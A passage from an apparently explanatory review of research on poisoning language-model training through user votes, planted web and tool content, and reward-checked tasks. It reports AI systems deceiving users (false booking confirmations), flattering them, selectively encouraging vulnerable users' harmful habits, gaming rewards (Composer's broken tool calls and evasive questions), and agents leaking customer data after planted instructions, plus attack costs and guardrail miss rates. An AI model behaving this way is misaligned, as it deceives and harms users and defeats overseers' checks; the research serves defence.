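In the code experiment, by contrast, the attacker's prompt contained an ordinary request for a program, and the model wrote the whole program itself. The certificate setting comes up at the same place in the code whether or not the prompt asks for a random choice, so what the model learned there could carry over to normal requests. If this explanation is correct, the attack is most dangerous when the attacker can confine the harmful change to one small decision in an answer the model would have written anyway. Insecure defaults in code are one example, and the choice of a brand in a recipe might be another.

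### A weaker result with DPO

Hilel and colleagues also repeated the experiment on the invented animals with DPO, using 2,000 examples and 10% poisoned pairs. The attacker's answer won in 11% of the multiple-choice questions and appeared in 5% of the open answers, though the paper's wording leaves it unclear whether the 11% is the final rate or the increase over the untrained model. They describe the effects as comparable to those of KTO and conclude that the weakness doesn't depend on the loss function. On the multiple-choice test, however, DPO raised the rate above the untrained model's 5% by far less than KTO, which had reached between 51% and 65%.

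The two-answer model doesn't predict such a difference. Suppose a service shows users two answers to the same prompt and asks which is better. The attacker gains only if exactly one of them is the wanted answer. This happens with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is again highest at *p* = 1/2. At the start of training, each such pair moves *s* by β/2 under DPO, so the expected push is β*p*(1 − *p*) per pair shown. Under KTO, an attacker who uses both upvotes and downvotes gets half that push from each answer, so two answers give the same expected push as one DPO pair.

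So the cause must be something the simple model leaves out, such as the training settings or how well each method generalizes a change from one prompt to another. The experiment covered only one model, one dataset size and one kind of target, which isn't enough to identify the cause.

Attackers with more control have still poisoned DPO successfully, as in the experiments with dishonest labels, so it would be a mistake to treat DPO as a defence. Jian and Yang hid their poison in images, and their attack stayed effective throughout five passes of DPO training on a vision-language model at a poison rate of 8%.

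### From the experiment to a live service

The experiments simulated the feedback process. According to Hilel and colleagues' appendix, a script assembled the training set from files of prepared statements and assigned upvotes and downvotes by a fixed rule, although they describe the attacker's responses as samples from the model. They showed separately that models produce such statements when asked. Combining the two steps is reasonable, because a statement that the model copies from the prompt is identical to the one in the file. However, they did not prompt a chatbot and vote on its actual replies, and some of Zephyr's real replies contained extra text that the prepared records did not.

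The work would also depend on the provider. At GPT-5's rate of 43%, an attacker who only upvotes would need about 465 conversations to collect 200 poisoned records. If the provider trained on a fifth of its votes, the attacker would need about 2,300. One person could manage that with a simple program, but thousands of nearly identical requests from one account would be easy to notice. A limit on each user's influence would also make the attacker open many accounts. Under the same two assumptions, the 5,000 poisoned examples behind the 16% result would take about 58,000 conversations.

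A provider that learns from written replies as well as votes might be easier to attack. If it trained with the method of Kleine Buening and colleagues, the attacker could let the model answer normally and then type a false correction, without first getting the model to produce the false answer. Nobody has yet combined the two lines of work, although Idan Shenfeld of MIT co-wrote both papers.

In their 2026 summary of the work, Hilel and colleagues say that preference tuning "can perform durable knowledge-level updates". Their multiple-choice results support a narrower claim, that votes can change which statements a model prefers. Their code experiment shows that votes can also change what a model writes in at least one case. The researchers have contacted major providers about the attack. No other group appears to have published a replication, whether on a larger model or with votes from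 a real service.

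## Feedback that rewards manipulation without any attacker

Votes can make a model worse even when every voter is honest. Training strengthens whatever people approve of, and people sometimes approve of answers that harm them or that they would reject if they knew more.

Suppose users ask the cooking assistant whether week-old chicken is still safe to eat. A malicious user might upvote reassuring answers so that the assistant gives other people dangerous advice, which would be an attack on tuning. Ordinary users might upvote the same answers because they hoped to keep the chicken, and this would also make the assistant more reassuring with everybody. Without anyone planning it, training could also produce an assistant that influences its own scores, for example by reassuring only people whose wording suggests they want reassurance, or by claiming to have checked the storage guidelines when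 it hasn't.

Nothing in training distinguishes an attacker's feedback from honest feedback, but an attacker wants a particular result, whereas honest feedback pushes the model towards whatever its users happen to reward.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI used in ChatGPT. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

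OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. It also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

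OpenAI hasn't published the weights, but a made-up example shows how a modest change can have a large effect. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer one point below a candid one, while the vote signal scores it two points above. If votes have weight *w* and the main signal has the rest, the flattering answer's total advantage is

$$-(1-w)+2w=3w-1$$

The flattering answer scores 0.4 points lower than the other answer when *w* is 0.2, and 0.2 points higher when *w* is 0.4. Under the penalised objective from the first section, with β at 0.1, a model that started out equally likely to give either answer would choose the flattering one 2% of the time when *w* is 0.2 and 88% of the time when *w* is 0.4.

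*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes the same path theoretically, from people's comparisons to a biased reward and then to a policy that agrees with users more than before. It also proposes a training constraint that stops agreement with the user's views from rising during preference tuning but otherwise keeps the model as close as possible to what normal tuning would produce.

OpenAI did not catch the problem in its tests before the release. Its offline tests generally looked good, but it had no test for sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty. The company also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their votes, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how they used the model. This was weak reassurance, because the company had just trained the model to earn such votes.

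Meta's experiment with heart reactions carried a similar risk. Han and colleagues found that their reward model's scores correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts across ten versions of the chatbot. The reward model therefore predicted very well whether users would like a new version, but its scores were little evidence of whether the version was accurate or safe. Han and colleagues recommend checking accuracy and safety separately.

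Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that GPT-4o's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released the update anyway because the data from users were positive, a decision it later called wrong. By Sunday 27 April, two days after completing the release, it had noticed a problem. It changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation, and the next day began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

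OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block a launch over behaviour problems even when user metrics looked good. It also planned an optional early test phase for some releases. In an earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

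The episode makes it likely that honest votes helped to make a major product worse, but it doesn't show how much they contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison with a model trained without the vote signal. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, as saying that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects, so part of the flattery may have come from instructions in the input.

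### Simulated users who reward bad advice

An experiment can isolate the effect of feedback. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, on feedback from users simulated by other language models, which rated each answer from 1 to 10. In each round, the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as upvoted and the lowest-rated sixteenth as downvoted, and the model was then updated with KTO.

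The experiments used four settings. In the first, the model acted as a therapy chatbot for people with problems such as gambling or drug use. In the second, it tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed, and the user couldn't see the error. In the third, users asked whether to try something risky, and in the fourth, they raised political topics.

At first, all the simulated users were what Williams and colleagues call gameable, meaning harmful behaviour could win their approval. Within a few rounds of training, the therapy chatbot was encouraging the habits its users wanted to keep. The booking assistant often claimed to have made a booking when it hadn't. The advice model left out the drawbacks of risky choices, and the political model agreed with extreme views. Similar behaviour appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

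The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by reducing the share of gameable users to as little as 2%. The model still learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could tell the groups apart because the prompt included notes about each user, which described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

A simple calculation shows why such notes matter. Suppose harmful encouragement raises a gameable user's rating by three points and lowers anyone else's by three. If 2% of users are gameable and the model encourages everyone, the average rating falls by 2.88 points. Now suppose a certain phrase appears in the notes of 90% of gameable users and 1% of the others. Among users with that phrase, the share who are gameable is

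$$\frac{0.02\times0.9}{0.02\times0.9+0.98\times0.01}=65\%$$

Encouraging only these users raises their average rating by about 0.9 points. Training can therefore reward harmful behaviour towards a small group even when the cue identifying the group is imperfect and most users would object.

The cue doesn't have to be related to gullibility. In one variant, half of the users were gameable and the notes differed only in each user's favourite colour. The model learned to give harmful encouragement to users who liked red but not to those who liked blue. It learned this faster than in the original version, perhaps because describing a user as gullible had made the safety-trained model more careful.

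In another variant, the conversations began identically, so the model had to identify gameable users from their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.

Williams and colleagues compare this to a backdoor that nobody planted. The trigger is a trait in the user's notes that ordinary tests rarely include. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

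### Why the countermeasures fell short

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training into every round. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety examples made up to 75% of the data. But it improved the model's scores on the public tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have underestimated the problem.

They also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped but worked poorly overall, for two reasons. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most clearly harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful by learning from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking setting, the filter often failed to recognise deception, even though the researchers had shown it the failed tool calls and told it the user couldn't see them.

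Filtering stopped the booking assistant from claiming false successes, but the model learned to discourage the user from booking instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. This avoided the bad rating for admitting the error and was harder for the filter to catch. The researchers also tried a more detailed scale of harm and used the rejected conversations as negative examples, but no version was clearly best.

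All the users were simulated, and some of the settings were contrived, with a booking tool that failed every time and risky choices that turned out well. Williams and colleagues reply that their argument needs only a small minority of real users to reward harmful answers. That is plausible, but their simulated minority rewarded such answers far more consistently than real people probably would.

### Model size and safety training

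In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) asked which models are most at risk. They adapted three of the settings and used GRPO to train 11 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were gameable. Another language model scored how strongly each answer encouraged the harmful behaviour or, in the political setting, sided with the user. The researchers measured how much higher this score was for gameable users than for the rest.

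The table shows the correlation between that difference and model size. A correlation of +1 would mean that larger models always targeted gameable users more, and −1 that they always targeted them less.

| Setting | Model's role | How gameable users differed | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Therapy chatbot | Notes described them as easily led | −0.84 |
| Advice on risky choices | General assistant | They wrote as if seeking approval | +0.81 |
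| Political questions | General assistant | They sounded set in their views | +0.72 |

The therapy and advice settings were otherwise similar, so Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice setting step by step to find out what caused the reversal. Telling the model it was a therapy chatbot was enough to remove the link between larger size and more harm. The result came close to the therapy setting's only after they also added notes about the users' vulnerability and made the two groups write in the same style. Larger models seem to respond more carefully to explicit warning signs, but they are also better at detecting and exploiting subtle ones.

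The evidence for the role of safety training is narrower than the study's title suggests. In the therapy setting, the researchers also trained two base models with about 7 billion parameters and no safety training. Both targeted gameable users about as much as the smallest chat models did, while chat models of the same size showed little or no such behaviour. This suggests that safety training protected the larger chat models in that setting. Eshuijs and colleagues did not report the same comparison for the other two settings, so their results don't show that safety training makes manipulation worse in any of the three settings.

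The researchers attribute the protection to GRPO, which can reinforce only answers that the model itself produces. Each run sampled 3,000 answers, half of them for gameable users. A model that gave gameable users harmful encouragement once in 100 answers would do so about 15 times in a run. At a rate of once in 10,000, it would probably produce no such answer for GRPO to reinforce. The researchers argue that the KTO method of Williams and colleagues offers less protection because it searches a large pool of conversations for the most highly rated ones, which can include a rare harmful answer. They trained only with GRPO, so they did not test this explanation for the difference.

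A developer can't easily tell in advance how strong the protection is. Three of the Qwen models, with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters, showed no targeting at the start of therapy training. The 4-billion-parameter model stayed that way for the first half of the run, then changed sharply and ended up worse than the two smallest models. Most safety benchmarks didn't predict the outcome either. A sycophancy test predicted it well in the advice setting, but not in the therapy setting.

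All 11 models are from 2024 or earlier. The political result depends heavily on individual models, and removing one lowered the correlation to as little as 0.12.

### How Composer avoided bad scores

Cursor has reported two cases in which Composer, the coding model it retrains on live use, exploited its reward. In both, the model avoided bad scores through gaps in how Cursor turned users' reactions into a reward. Neither case involved misleading users to win their approval.

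Composer often has to call a tool, for example to read a file. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. As Jackson and colleagues explain, Composer learned to produce a broken call on tasks that it was likely to fail, because it then never received a negative reward. To see why this pays, suppose success earns +1, failure earns −1, and a discarded example counts as 0. On a task with a 30% chance of success, an honest attempt has an expected reward of

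$$0.3\times1+0.7\times(-1)=-0.4$$

so a broken call is the better choice. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. In the illustration, a broken call would then earn −1, less than an honest attempt.

The second problem was that part of the reward depended on the code Composer changed, so it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Some of those questions were useful, which made the behaviour harder to judge from a single conversation. But the reward gave Composer no incentive to go back to editing, and the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed through monitoring and changed the reward function.

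### Do real users expose the problem?

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to hide. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and notice when the model doesn't help. Developers can then treat each attempt to exploit the reward as a bug report.

This is convincing for Composer, because a programmer who asked for a change and got a question can see immediately that the code hasn't changed. But the users' reactions alone didn't correct the model, and the faulty reward kept pushing it in the wrong direction until Cursor's staff looked at the editing rate and intervened.

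GPT-4o's flattery was also visible in every conversation, and OpenAI recognised it within days of the full release. But users in the earlier trial had seen the same behaviour and seemed to like it. Opinions remained divided afterwards. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed online discussions about ChatGPT and found positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour in about 10% of the discussions. One person in the study was convinced by ChatGPT's praise that a project would succeed and later regretted trusting it, but would probably have given those conversations a thumbs-up at the time.

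Votes from real conversations show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) compares ordinary chatbot conversations with those that had the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The risky conversations received an above-average share of thumbs-up votes. The share was also above average when the chatbot had actually distorted a user's beliefs, but well below average when it had distorted their value judgements or actions. A possible reason is that people can regret something they did, but don't know that a belief they have just adopted is false.

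Some errors escape even people who are looking for them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), human evaluators checked models' answers from before and after standard preference training. On programming tasks, the trained models produced partly incorrect programs that passed every test the evaluators wrote. These programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for.

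A false booking confirmation would stay hidden for longer, because the user finds out only on arriving at the hotel, long after rating the conversation. If the harm affects few people, the company may not notice it even when they complain. Suppose 1% of users complain in a normal month, and a change in the model doubles that rate among a vulnerable 2%. The overall rate rises only to 1.02%. Ratings may not reveal the harm either, because the vulnerable users in the simulated therapy sessions gave higher ratings than before.

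Real users are therefore likely to expose a problem quickly if it is visible, unwelcome and common. They are a poor safeguard against behaviour that they enjoy at the time, can't check, or rarely encounter, as with a backdoor that has a rare trigger.

### What accidental shifts imply about attacks

A deliberate attacker would use the same feedback channel. Williams and colleagues suggest that users could train a model, on purpose or by accident, to behave harmfully only towards people with their own profile. The favourite-colour experiment supports part of this idea by showing that ratings can link harmful behaviour to an arbitrary cue without any planted text that mentions the connection.

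But half of the users in the experiment rewarded the harmful behaviour, far more than an attacker could expect. Even 2% would be 10 million people on ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update, according to OpenAI. A few hundred accounts might still matter on an obscure subject, but these experiments didn't test that.

An attacker also needs a particular result, such as making a model repeat one false claim about a company, whereas an accidental shift can take any form that earns a reward. When the filter blocked false booking confirmations, for example, the model learned another way to avoid bad ratings. The model also has to produce the attacker's claim before anyone can upvote it, while flattery and reassurance already appear in ordinary answers. The direct evidence on chosen targets is still the experiment with hostile votes, in which the model came to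 prefer false headlines but almost never stated them when asked open questions.

The accidental cases are more relevant to an attacker whose aim matches what many users already reward. In the made-up example with two reward signals, flattery wins once votes have more than a third of the weight. If honest votes have already brought a model close to such a threshold, a few dishonest ones could push it over. For instance, someone promoting a risky investment might only need to make the model slightly more encouraging towards people who already want to buy.

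## Web pages, tools and tasks that teach an agent unsafe behaviour

An agent in training learns from the web pages it visits, the tools it calls and the tasks that a program scores, so an attacker who controls any of these can influence what it learns. In environment poisoning, the attacker plants content where an agent will encounter it while collecting traces for training, so that the agent's manipulated behaviour enters the training data. In the main experiment of this kind, planted text made a teacher model leak private data, and the students trained on its traces did the same in nearly every test. A related attack adds scored tasks that reward the model only when it behaves unsafely.

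### The idea in reinforcement-learning theory

The term is older than language-model agents. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, studied an attacker who wants a learning agent to adopt a particular policy and can change only the world in which it learns. That world has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward *R(s,a)* for taking action *a* in state *s*, and a probability of moving to each possible next state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest average reward per step, ρ. The attacker changes the rewards or the transition probabilities until the target policy π† beats every other policy π by a margin ε:

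$$\rho(\pi_\dagger)\ \ge\ \rho(\pi)+\varepsilon$$

Comparing π† with every other policy would be hopeless, since an agent with 20 states and 10 actions has 10²⁰ of them. Rakhsha and colleagues proved that the attacker needs to check only the policies that differ from π† in a single state, of which there are 180 in this case. If an agent could gain by taking action *a* in state *s* instead, the attacker can remove the incentive by lowering *R(s,a)* by

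$$\chi(s,a)=\max\left(0,\ \frac{\rho(\pi')-\rho(\pi_\dagger)+\varepsilon}{\mu(s)}\right)$$

where π′ is the policy that deviates in this one state and μ(s) is the share of its time that it spends there.

Suppose a delivery robot spends half its time loading boxes and half driving, however carefully it loads. Careful loading earns 1 point and careless loading 0.4, so careful loading raises the average reward by 0.3. An attacker who wants careless loading to have an average reward 0.05 higher than careful loading has to cut the reward for careful loading by (0.3 + 0.05) / 0.5 = 0.7, from 1 to 0.3. To make the change less conspicuous, the attacker could instead take 0.35 from careful loading and add 0.35 to careless loading.

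An attacker who can change rewards freely can make any policy the best one, but changing only the transitions doesn't always work. If every action in the target policy earned 0.4 and every alternative earned 1, the target policy would average 0.4 whatever the transitions, and every other policy would average at least that much. Rakhsha and colleagues still considered transitions the more natural target in some applications, including conversational agents, whose state is the conversation so far. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and Devidze, 2020), a longer treatment, covers attackers who can manipulate both rewards and transitions.

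These proofs assume that the attacker knows every reward and transition probability in the original environment, though not the agent's learning algorithm. Nobody knows all of these for the web. The proofs also concern agents that maximise reward, whereas a student trained on a teacher's traces imitates them. The theory therefore provides the idea behind the attack on traces but does not guarantee that the attack works. It fits the attack on scored tasks more closely.

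### From a planted page to a training example

A language-model agent receives its user's instructions and the contents of a web page as text in the same input, and it may obey a sentence on the page as if the user had written it. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls this failure to separate commands from content "instruction boundary collapse".

Suppose the cooking company wants to train a small agent to buy ingredients online. It records a large teacher model placing thousands of orders and uses the recordings as training data. One shop's page contains an instruction for visiting agents to send the customer's details to an outside server. The teacher sends the details, then finishes the order. The company checks that the right groceries are in the basket and keeps the recording, so the small agent learns both to buy the groceries and to send the customer's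 details to the server.

Filtering for successful runs doesn't reduce the share of poisoned traces, because the leak doesn't interfere with the purchase. If the teacher completes 40% of its orders whether or not it leaks anything, the filter keeps 40% of the poisoned traces and 40% of the clean ones.

Boisvert and colleagues tested this kind of attack on two standard benchmarks. The first, τ-Bench, simulates customer service for an online shop, where the agent looks up and changes orders by calling tools. The attacker controlled one tool, which appeared to keep compliance records, and used its output to instruct the agent to send the customer's personal details to a remote server. The teacher's runs produced 4,000 training samples, 200 of them poisoned.

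The second benchmark, WebArena, consists of simulated websites. The researchers collected traces there with NNetNav, an existing method that needs no human supervision. Hundreds of explorer agents with different personalities browsed the sites. After every four steps, up to a limit of 40, another model read a summary of what the explorer had done and wrote a goal that would explain it. A further model scored how much sense the trace made as an attempt at that goal, and the researchers kept only traces with high scores. All of these models were copies of Llama-3.1-70B.

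A poisoned trace therefore had to get past two models, which Boisvert and colleagues say made the attack fairly difficult. Even so, 1,242 of the 54,000 samples in the final dataset (2.3%) were poisoned. They probably got through because the judges assessed whether the agent's actions fitted its goal, and an agent can pursue a sensible goal while leaking data.

These counts include only the samples that reached the dataset. They don't show how many planted pages the teacher read without obeying, or how many poisoned traces the judges discarded, so an attacker couldn't use them to work out how many pages to plant. The researchers also placed the text on pages that the explorers were going to visit. On the open web, getting the teacher to load a planted page could be the hardest part.

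### What the students learned

Boisvert and colleagues tuned Qwen-2.5-7B on the tool traces and Llama-3.1-8B on the web traces. They then gave the tuned agents new tasks in which the planted text appeared again. They counted an attack as successful if the agent sent the data to the attacker's address.

| | Tool benchmark | Web benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned samples | 200 of 4,000 (5%) | 1,242 of 54,000 (2.3%) |
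| Attack success before tuning | 17% | 41% |
| Attack success after tuning | 100% | 91.65% |
| Tasks completed before tuning | 22.6% | 0.6% |
| Tasks completed after tuning | 43.8% | 16.3% |

A developer who measured only how many tasks the students completed would have seen a clear improvement on both benchmarks.

Training on the teacher's traces changed the students' weights in the attacker's favor, so this is not just ordinary prompt injection, even though the planted text is itself an instruction. The same text worked on the students in 17% and 41% of tasks before that training, and far more often afterward.

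But the untrained students are an imperfect comparison, because tuning on any traces teaches a model to operate its tools. A student trained on clean traces might also have become better at carrying out planted instructions. That can hardly explain the whole effect on the web benchmark, because the untrained Llama model could already issue the harmful command there. It obeyed the planted text in 41% of the tasks, though it completed almost none of them. A student tuned on the same traces without the poison would have shown how much of the increase came from the poison.

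The test also left the planted instruction in place. Under the definition in the second section, an attack on tuning has fully succeeded only if the behaviour no longer depends on the instructions that first produced it. Boisvert and colleagues showed that a student model became much more obedient to one planted text. They did not test whether it would leak data after seeing only a harmless part of that text, or whether it became more obedient to other planted instructions.

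Their experiments with direct poisoning, where the trigger was innocent-looking text that contained no instruction, suggest that a harmless cue could be enough. On the tool benchmark, 40 poisoned samples had no effect, 80 produced an attack success rate of 1%, and 100 produced 97%. On the web benchmark, 225 samples was the smallest number that had any effect, and 454 samples, or 1% of the data, produced a success rate of 99.1%. These small numbers are consistent with what Souly and colleagues found for planted instruction-tuning examples.

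The number of poisoned samples needed for a backdoor varies, however. With innocent-looking text on the web benchmark, 454 poisoned samples had been enough for a 99.1% success rate. When Boisvert and colleagues replaced that text with a string of random characters, poisoning 5% of the data, or about five times as many samples, gave a success rate of only 8.4%. The success rate reached 59% at a poison rate of 25%, but by then the agent had also become worse at its normal tasks.

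In another test, the researchers taught a web agent to go to the attacker's site when the trigger appeared, instead of leaking data. The agent did so in 69% of tasks but completed only 5% of them, because it had left the site where the task was. If a teacher had produced such traces, a filter for successful runs would probably have removed most of them. The attack on traces therefore works best for harm that an agent can do while still completing its task, such as sending data or changing a permission.

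### What screening models caught

A cautious developer would check the traces before training on them. Boisvert and colleagues ran the poisoned datasets through four guardrail models, language models trained to flag unsafe text. For the environment-poisoning data, the table shows how often each model flagged poisoned samples and how often it wrongly flagged clean ones.

| Screening model | Web: poison caught | Web: false alarms | Tools: poison caught | Tools: false alarms |
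|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 69.3% | 0.0% | 9.7% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 6.6% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 50.3% |

A detection rate is of little use without the false-alarm rate. On the web data, GPT-OSS-Safeguard would flag about 82 poisoned samples and nearly 3,200 clean ones, so a flag from this model is very weak evidence that a sample is poisoned.

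AprielGuard did much better on the same data. It would remove about 861 of the 1,242 poisoned samples and leave about 381 (the paper prints 372). Boisvert and colleagues consider this enough for an attack because it is well above the 225 samples at which a backdoor first appeared on the web benchmark. But that threshold comes from their direct poisoning experiments, which used a different trigger and finished traces written by the attacker. The 381 samples also fall between the 225 that barely worked and the 454 that worked almost every time. Someone would have to train a student on the screened data to find out how well the attack would work.

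The calculation also assumes that the developer only deletes the flagged samples. With 861 alarms and almost no false ones, a developer would have good reason to check what the flagged samples had in common. In this experiment they shared the planted text, and a simple search for it should have found most of the rest.

On the tool data, GPT-OSS-Safeguard caught the most poison, but the researchers calculate that 158 of the 200 poisoned samples would remain, more than the 100 that gave 97% success with direct poisoning. This result depends on how they counted, because they gave the model credit only if it flagged the part of the trace with the planted text. The model also flagged the addresses and card numbers that customer-service conversations contain. A developer who discarded every trace with any flag would have removed more of the poison, along with about half of the clean data.

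The four models were even less useful against direct poisoning, where the traces contained no planted instruction. On the web data, the model with the best detection rate caught 7.5% of poisoned samples and raised false alarms on 9.3% of clean ones. On the tool data, the best rate was 7.8%, with false alarms on 51.8% of clean samples. AprielGuard, which had caught 69.3% of the web samples from environment poisoning, caught 3.2%.

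Guardrails can also monitor an agent while it works. The attack on the tool benchmark still succeeded every time when either Granite Guardian or a second system, LlamaFirewall, checked what the tuned student models read and did. On the web benchmark, LlamaFirewall reduced the attack's success rate from 91.65% to 84.55%, and Granite Guardian made no real difference.

Boisvert and colleagues argue that these systems fail because they judge each step by itself. An agent that sends a customer's address to an outside server may be arranging a delivery or leaking private data, and it is only possible to tell which from the user's request and the rest of the run. They also tried Watch the Weights, a detector that looks inside the model instead of reading its text. It finds the main directions in which tuning changed the weights, and raises an alarm when activity inside the model lines up with them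 in an unusual way. It caught every attack but also flagged 97% of harmless tasks on the tool benchmark and 100% on the web benchmark, because the sample data the developer must supply to show it normal activity differed too much from the agent's actual work.

### Tasks that pay for unsafe answers

*Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that someone who can add tasks to the training set can plant a backdoor during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers. The attacker can do this without changing the checker.

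The attack exploits a checker that evaluates only the solution. Each planted task combines an ordinary problem with a harmful request, so that the model earns the reward only if it both complies with the request and solves the problem. The checker works as its developer intended, but the training reinforces the whole response, including the harmful part. This is close to the attack that Rakhsha and colleagues analysed, since the attacker changes the environment until the policy they want earns the most reward.

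Guo and colleagues trained with GRPO, using groups of eight answers. If two answers in a group comply and solve the problem while the other six refuse, the update makes compliance more likely, so the next group will probably contain more unsafe answers.

This can start only if the model sometimes complies, because a group of eight refusals teaches it nothing. The chance that a group contains at least one unsafe answer is

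$$1-(1-p)^8$$

where *p* is the probability that a single answer is unsafe. With *p* at 12%, about 64% of groups would contain one. With *p* at 1%, only 8% would, but 200 planted tasks over five passes produce 1,000 groups, of which about 77 would still give the attacker something to reinforce, provided that the unsafe answers also solved the problem. Safety training makes unsafe answers rare in most models without removing them, and Guo and colleagues found that harmful answers turned up more often the more times they sampled.

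The attack added 200 planted tasks to each of three training sets: 8,000 mathematics problems, 13,000 science questions and 10,000 programming tasks. The average poison rate was about 2%. The table shows how often five models gave harmful answers to harmful requests that came with the trigger.

| Model | Before training | After mathematics | After science | After programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
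| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.1% | 74.4% | 71.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.9% | 67.1% | 61.9% | 64.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10.1% | 64.3% | 60.5% | 62.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 24.6% | 73.2% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Llama3-8B | 9.0% | 75.7% | 72.9% | 76.3% |

The average rises from 14% to 69%, or by 55 percentage points. Guo and colleagues report an average effect of 73%, which doesn't match these figures. The same models trained without the planted tasks stayed between 11% and 26%, so normal training on mathematics, science or code does not explain the change.

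Ordinary tests would not have revealed the attack. The models with planted tasks scored within 1.4 points of the cleanly trained models on the subjects they were being trained in, and within 0.6 points on a safety test without the trigger. Changing the amount of clean data made little difference as long as the number of planted tasks stayed the same. This extends the pattern seen in instruction tuning to a method that rewards the model's own answers.

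The trigger works as a jailbreak even on a model that has never trained on it, but only weakly. The same concern applies to Boisvert and colleagues' planted text. On JailbreakBench, a public collection of harmful requests, the original Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 2% of plain requests and 18% of those with the trigger. After training on the planted tasks, it gave harmful answers to 59% of requests with the trigger.

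Reinforcement learning needed 200 planted tasks to produce roughly the same effect as about 50 planted examples in instruction tuning, but the effect spread further. Guo and colleagues compared 200 of each on Qwen2.5-3B, using two tests unlike the training data: harmful tasks for agents and requests for harmful code. The model complied in 38.9% of cases after instruction tuning and 81.9% after reinforcement learning. The researchers suggest that a model memorises particular responses during instruction tuning, whereas a model that learns from rewards comes across many kinds of harmful answer by itself and strengthens them all. Rando and Tramèr saw a similar difference when reinforcement learning spread their trigger to topics they had not poisoned.

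The reinforcement-learning backdoor was also harder to suppress. Against two backdoor defences, CleanGen and CROW, it succeeded 57% and 61% of the time, compared with 28.5% and 23.5% for the instruction-tuning version.

Longer reasoning didn't reduce the harmful answers either. Guo and colleagues repeated the attack on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to reason in writing before answering. Its rate of harmful answers to requests with the trigger rose from 22.5% to 84.2% after training on mathematics. The rate was 83% when the model reasoned briefly and 87% when it reasoned at length, a difference too small to show that longer reasoning makes the attack worse.

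This attack is less widely useful than one that makes an agent leak information. Guo and colleagues have shown only that it can make a model answer requests it should refuse. The trigger is a lengthy set of instructions, which they concede is easier to detect than the short triggers common in instruction tuning. Someone has to supply the trigger each time, so the attack most obviously helps an attacker who wants harmful answers for themselves. The attacker also needs to get tasks into the training set, which is plausible when developers collect problems from the web and public coding sites, as was done for two of these three datasets. However, a mathematics problem has no reason to contain a harmful request, so a developer who checked the prompts for such requests before training would have a good chance of finding the planted ones.

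### How far the results reach

All the students and attacked models had between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest current models are thought to have. Boisvert and colleagues tested environment poisoning on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They also compared four sizes of Qwen 2.5 at a 5% poison rate, apparently with direct poisoning, and found that larger students in that range were no safer. The attack succeeded in 47% of tasks with the 3-billion-parameter model and in 99.7% with the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter models.

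The trend may not hold for newer models. When Li and colleagues reran attacks from the fine-tuning literature, some that edit a model's weights directly were much less effective on recent open models. Environment poisoning depends on the teacher as much as on the student, and the web experiment used a teacher from 2024. A newer teacher might ignore planted text more often, leaving the student fewer poisoned traces to learn from. But the false memories that Pulipaka and colleagues planted through outside material also worked on GPT-5.5, so newer models aren't necessarily safe.

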